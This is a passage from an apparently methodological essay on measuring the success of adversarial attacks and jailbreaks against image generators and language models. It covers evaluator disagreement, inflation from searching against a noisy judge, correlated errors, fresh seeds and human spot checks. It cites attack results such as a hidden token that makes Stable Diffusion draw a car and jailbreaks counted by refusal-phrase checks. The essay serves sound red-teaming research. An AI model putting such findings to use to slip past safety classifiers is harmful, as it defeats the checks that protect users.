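The overlap is only partial because Stable Diffusion receives a separate list of numbers for each token, while the CLIP score reduces the whole text to one embedding. The generator may therefore use information that the score loses. Liu and colleagues also found an artificial token that made Stable Diffusion always draw a car when they added it to "A photo of a cat". The altered prompt still had a higher CLIP similarity to the original (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). An evaluator who compared only the prompts would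 therefore miss the car in the images.

Du and colleagues used a CLIP classifier to guide their search for prompts that make Stable Diffusion fail to generate the requested subject. Their method combines a shared component with a search against the measure. Such a search can favour images whose subject is present but hard for CLIP to recognise.

Replacing the CLIP score with a vision-language judge doesn't always solve the problem. CLIP-FlanT5, for example, contains CLIP's image encoder, so it may miss the same visual details even though its language model handles word order better.

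### How much rates change with a different evaluator

Few papers on image attacks report their success rates under a second automatic evaluator. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does, rescoring part of its results for six safeguards with a different detector of unsafe images. The three highest success rates, 100%, 98.95% and 93.68%, all fell to 84.21%. The other three rose, from 80.00% to 86.32%, from 55.79% to 58.95% and from 36.84% to 38.95%. The average fell from 77.5% to 72.8%.

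The paper takes this as evidence that its results don't depend on the detector. The overall level stayed fairly similar, but the safeguard with the fourth-highest rate under the original detector had the highest under the new one. The highest rates may have fallen because of selection, since they are the most likely to include errors that raised them. But a rate of 100% can't rise, and the two detectors may also define unsafe content differently. Neither detector measures whether the image matches a target.

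*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) scored images from several generators with three safety classifiers and also found that success depended on the classifier, along with the generator and the style of the prompt.

Larger changes appear in research on language models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, a check for refusal phrases gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a judge based on the model Qwen3 gave 2.7%. In a sample of 50 responses, most of which the phrase check had counted as successes, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The gap arose because the phrase check didn't test whether a response answered the request, so it isn't evidence of how much optimising an attack against a measure inflates its success rate.

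Their repeated-sampling experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their evaluation methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by the check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. An informal manual check gave about 42%. The extra attempts produced some real successes, but the weaker measures also counted many failures as successes.

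Using the same model for the search and the final decision doesn't always give the highest success rate. The PAIR attack used Qwen3 to guide a search of at most nine responses. Its success rate was 20.7% by the Qwen3 judge and 46.0% by the trained classifier. The search was small, and the two evaluators define success differently, so the Qwen3 rate may still be somewhat inflated.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) compared two evaluators on the same responses from language models. The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Measured against a separate verifier, the evaluators were 89% and 72% accurate in those 22 categories.

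### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator removes the inflation only to the extent that its errors are unrelated to those of the evaluator used in the search. In the worked example, about 0.07 of the best prompt's score is error. If a second evaluator has errors of the same size that correlate at $\rho$ with the first evaluator's errors, the expected inflation under the second is

$$\rho \times 0.07$$

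It is zero when the errors are unrelated and about 0.035 when their correlation is 0.5. Using a model with a different name is therefore not enough, because two versions of CLIP may share many errors. The evaluator can estimate the correlation from images that people have labelled.

Researchers also have to keep the second evaluator out of the attack's development. If they try 20 versions of an attack and publish the one that this evaluator scores highest, they have selected for its errors too.

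Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip this check. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports 14 milliseconds per image for CLIPScore and 500 for the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. At those speeds, scoring 25,000 images during a search would take about six minutes with CLIPScore and three and a half hours with LLaVA-OneVision. But the check only requires scoring the images from the final prompts, which takes LLaVA-OneVision seconds for each target.

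Using several evaluators in the search also helps. Averaging four evaluators whose errors are equally large and unrelated would reduce the inflation in the worked example from about 0.07 to 0.02. But each evaluator has to measure the right thing. In Ma and colleagues' tests of colours, shapes, positions and other details, choosing images by ImageReward alone beat a combination of three scores in all six categories, which the researchers attribute partly to the aesthetic score in the combination. The search can also exploit errors that all its evaluators share, so at least one evaluator should be kept out of the search.

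### Fresh seeds and human checks

A search can select prompts that succeeded only because of lucky seeds, even if the judge is perfect. Suppose it tries 5,000 prompts, each of which produces the target in 10% of its images, and a prompt succeeds if at least three of five images match. Each prompt has about a 0.86% chance of success, so around 43 will succeed by luck. When the evaluator generates five new images for those 43 prompts, each again has only a 0.86% chance of success.

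The final success rate should therefore be measured on seeds that the search never used. If the attacker's claim is about one particular seed, as when SAGE changes the starting noise itself, new seeds would test a different claim. New seeds also don't help when a prompt reliably produces images that fool the judge.

People can usually spot such images quickly, and the highest-scoring images are the best place to look because errors in the attack's favour are concentrated there. But a few examples can't support a strong conclusion. If people check a random 20 of the images that an attack counts as its best successes and all 20 match, up to 14% of those successes could still be false at 95% confidence. The check also misses matches that the judge rejected, so it doesn't replace labelling a random sample of all the attack's images.
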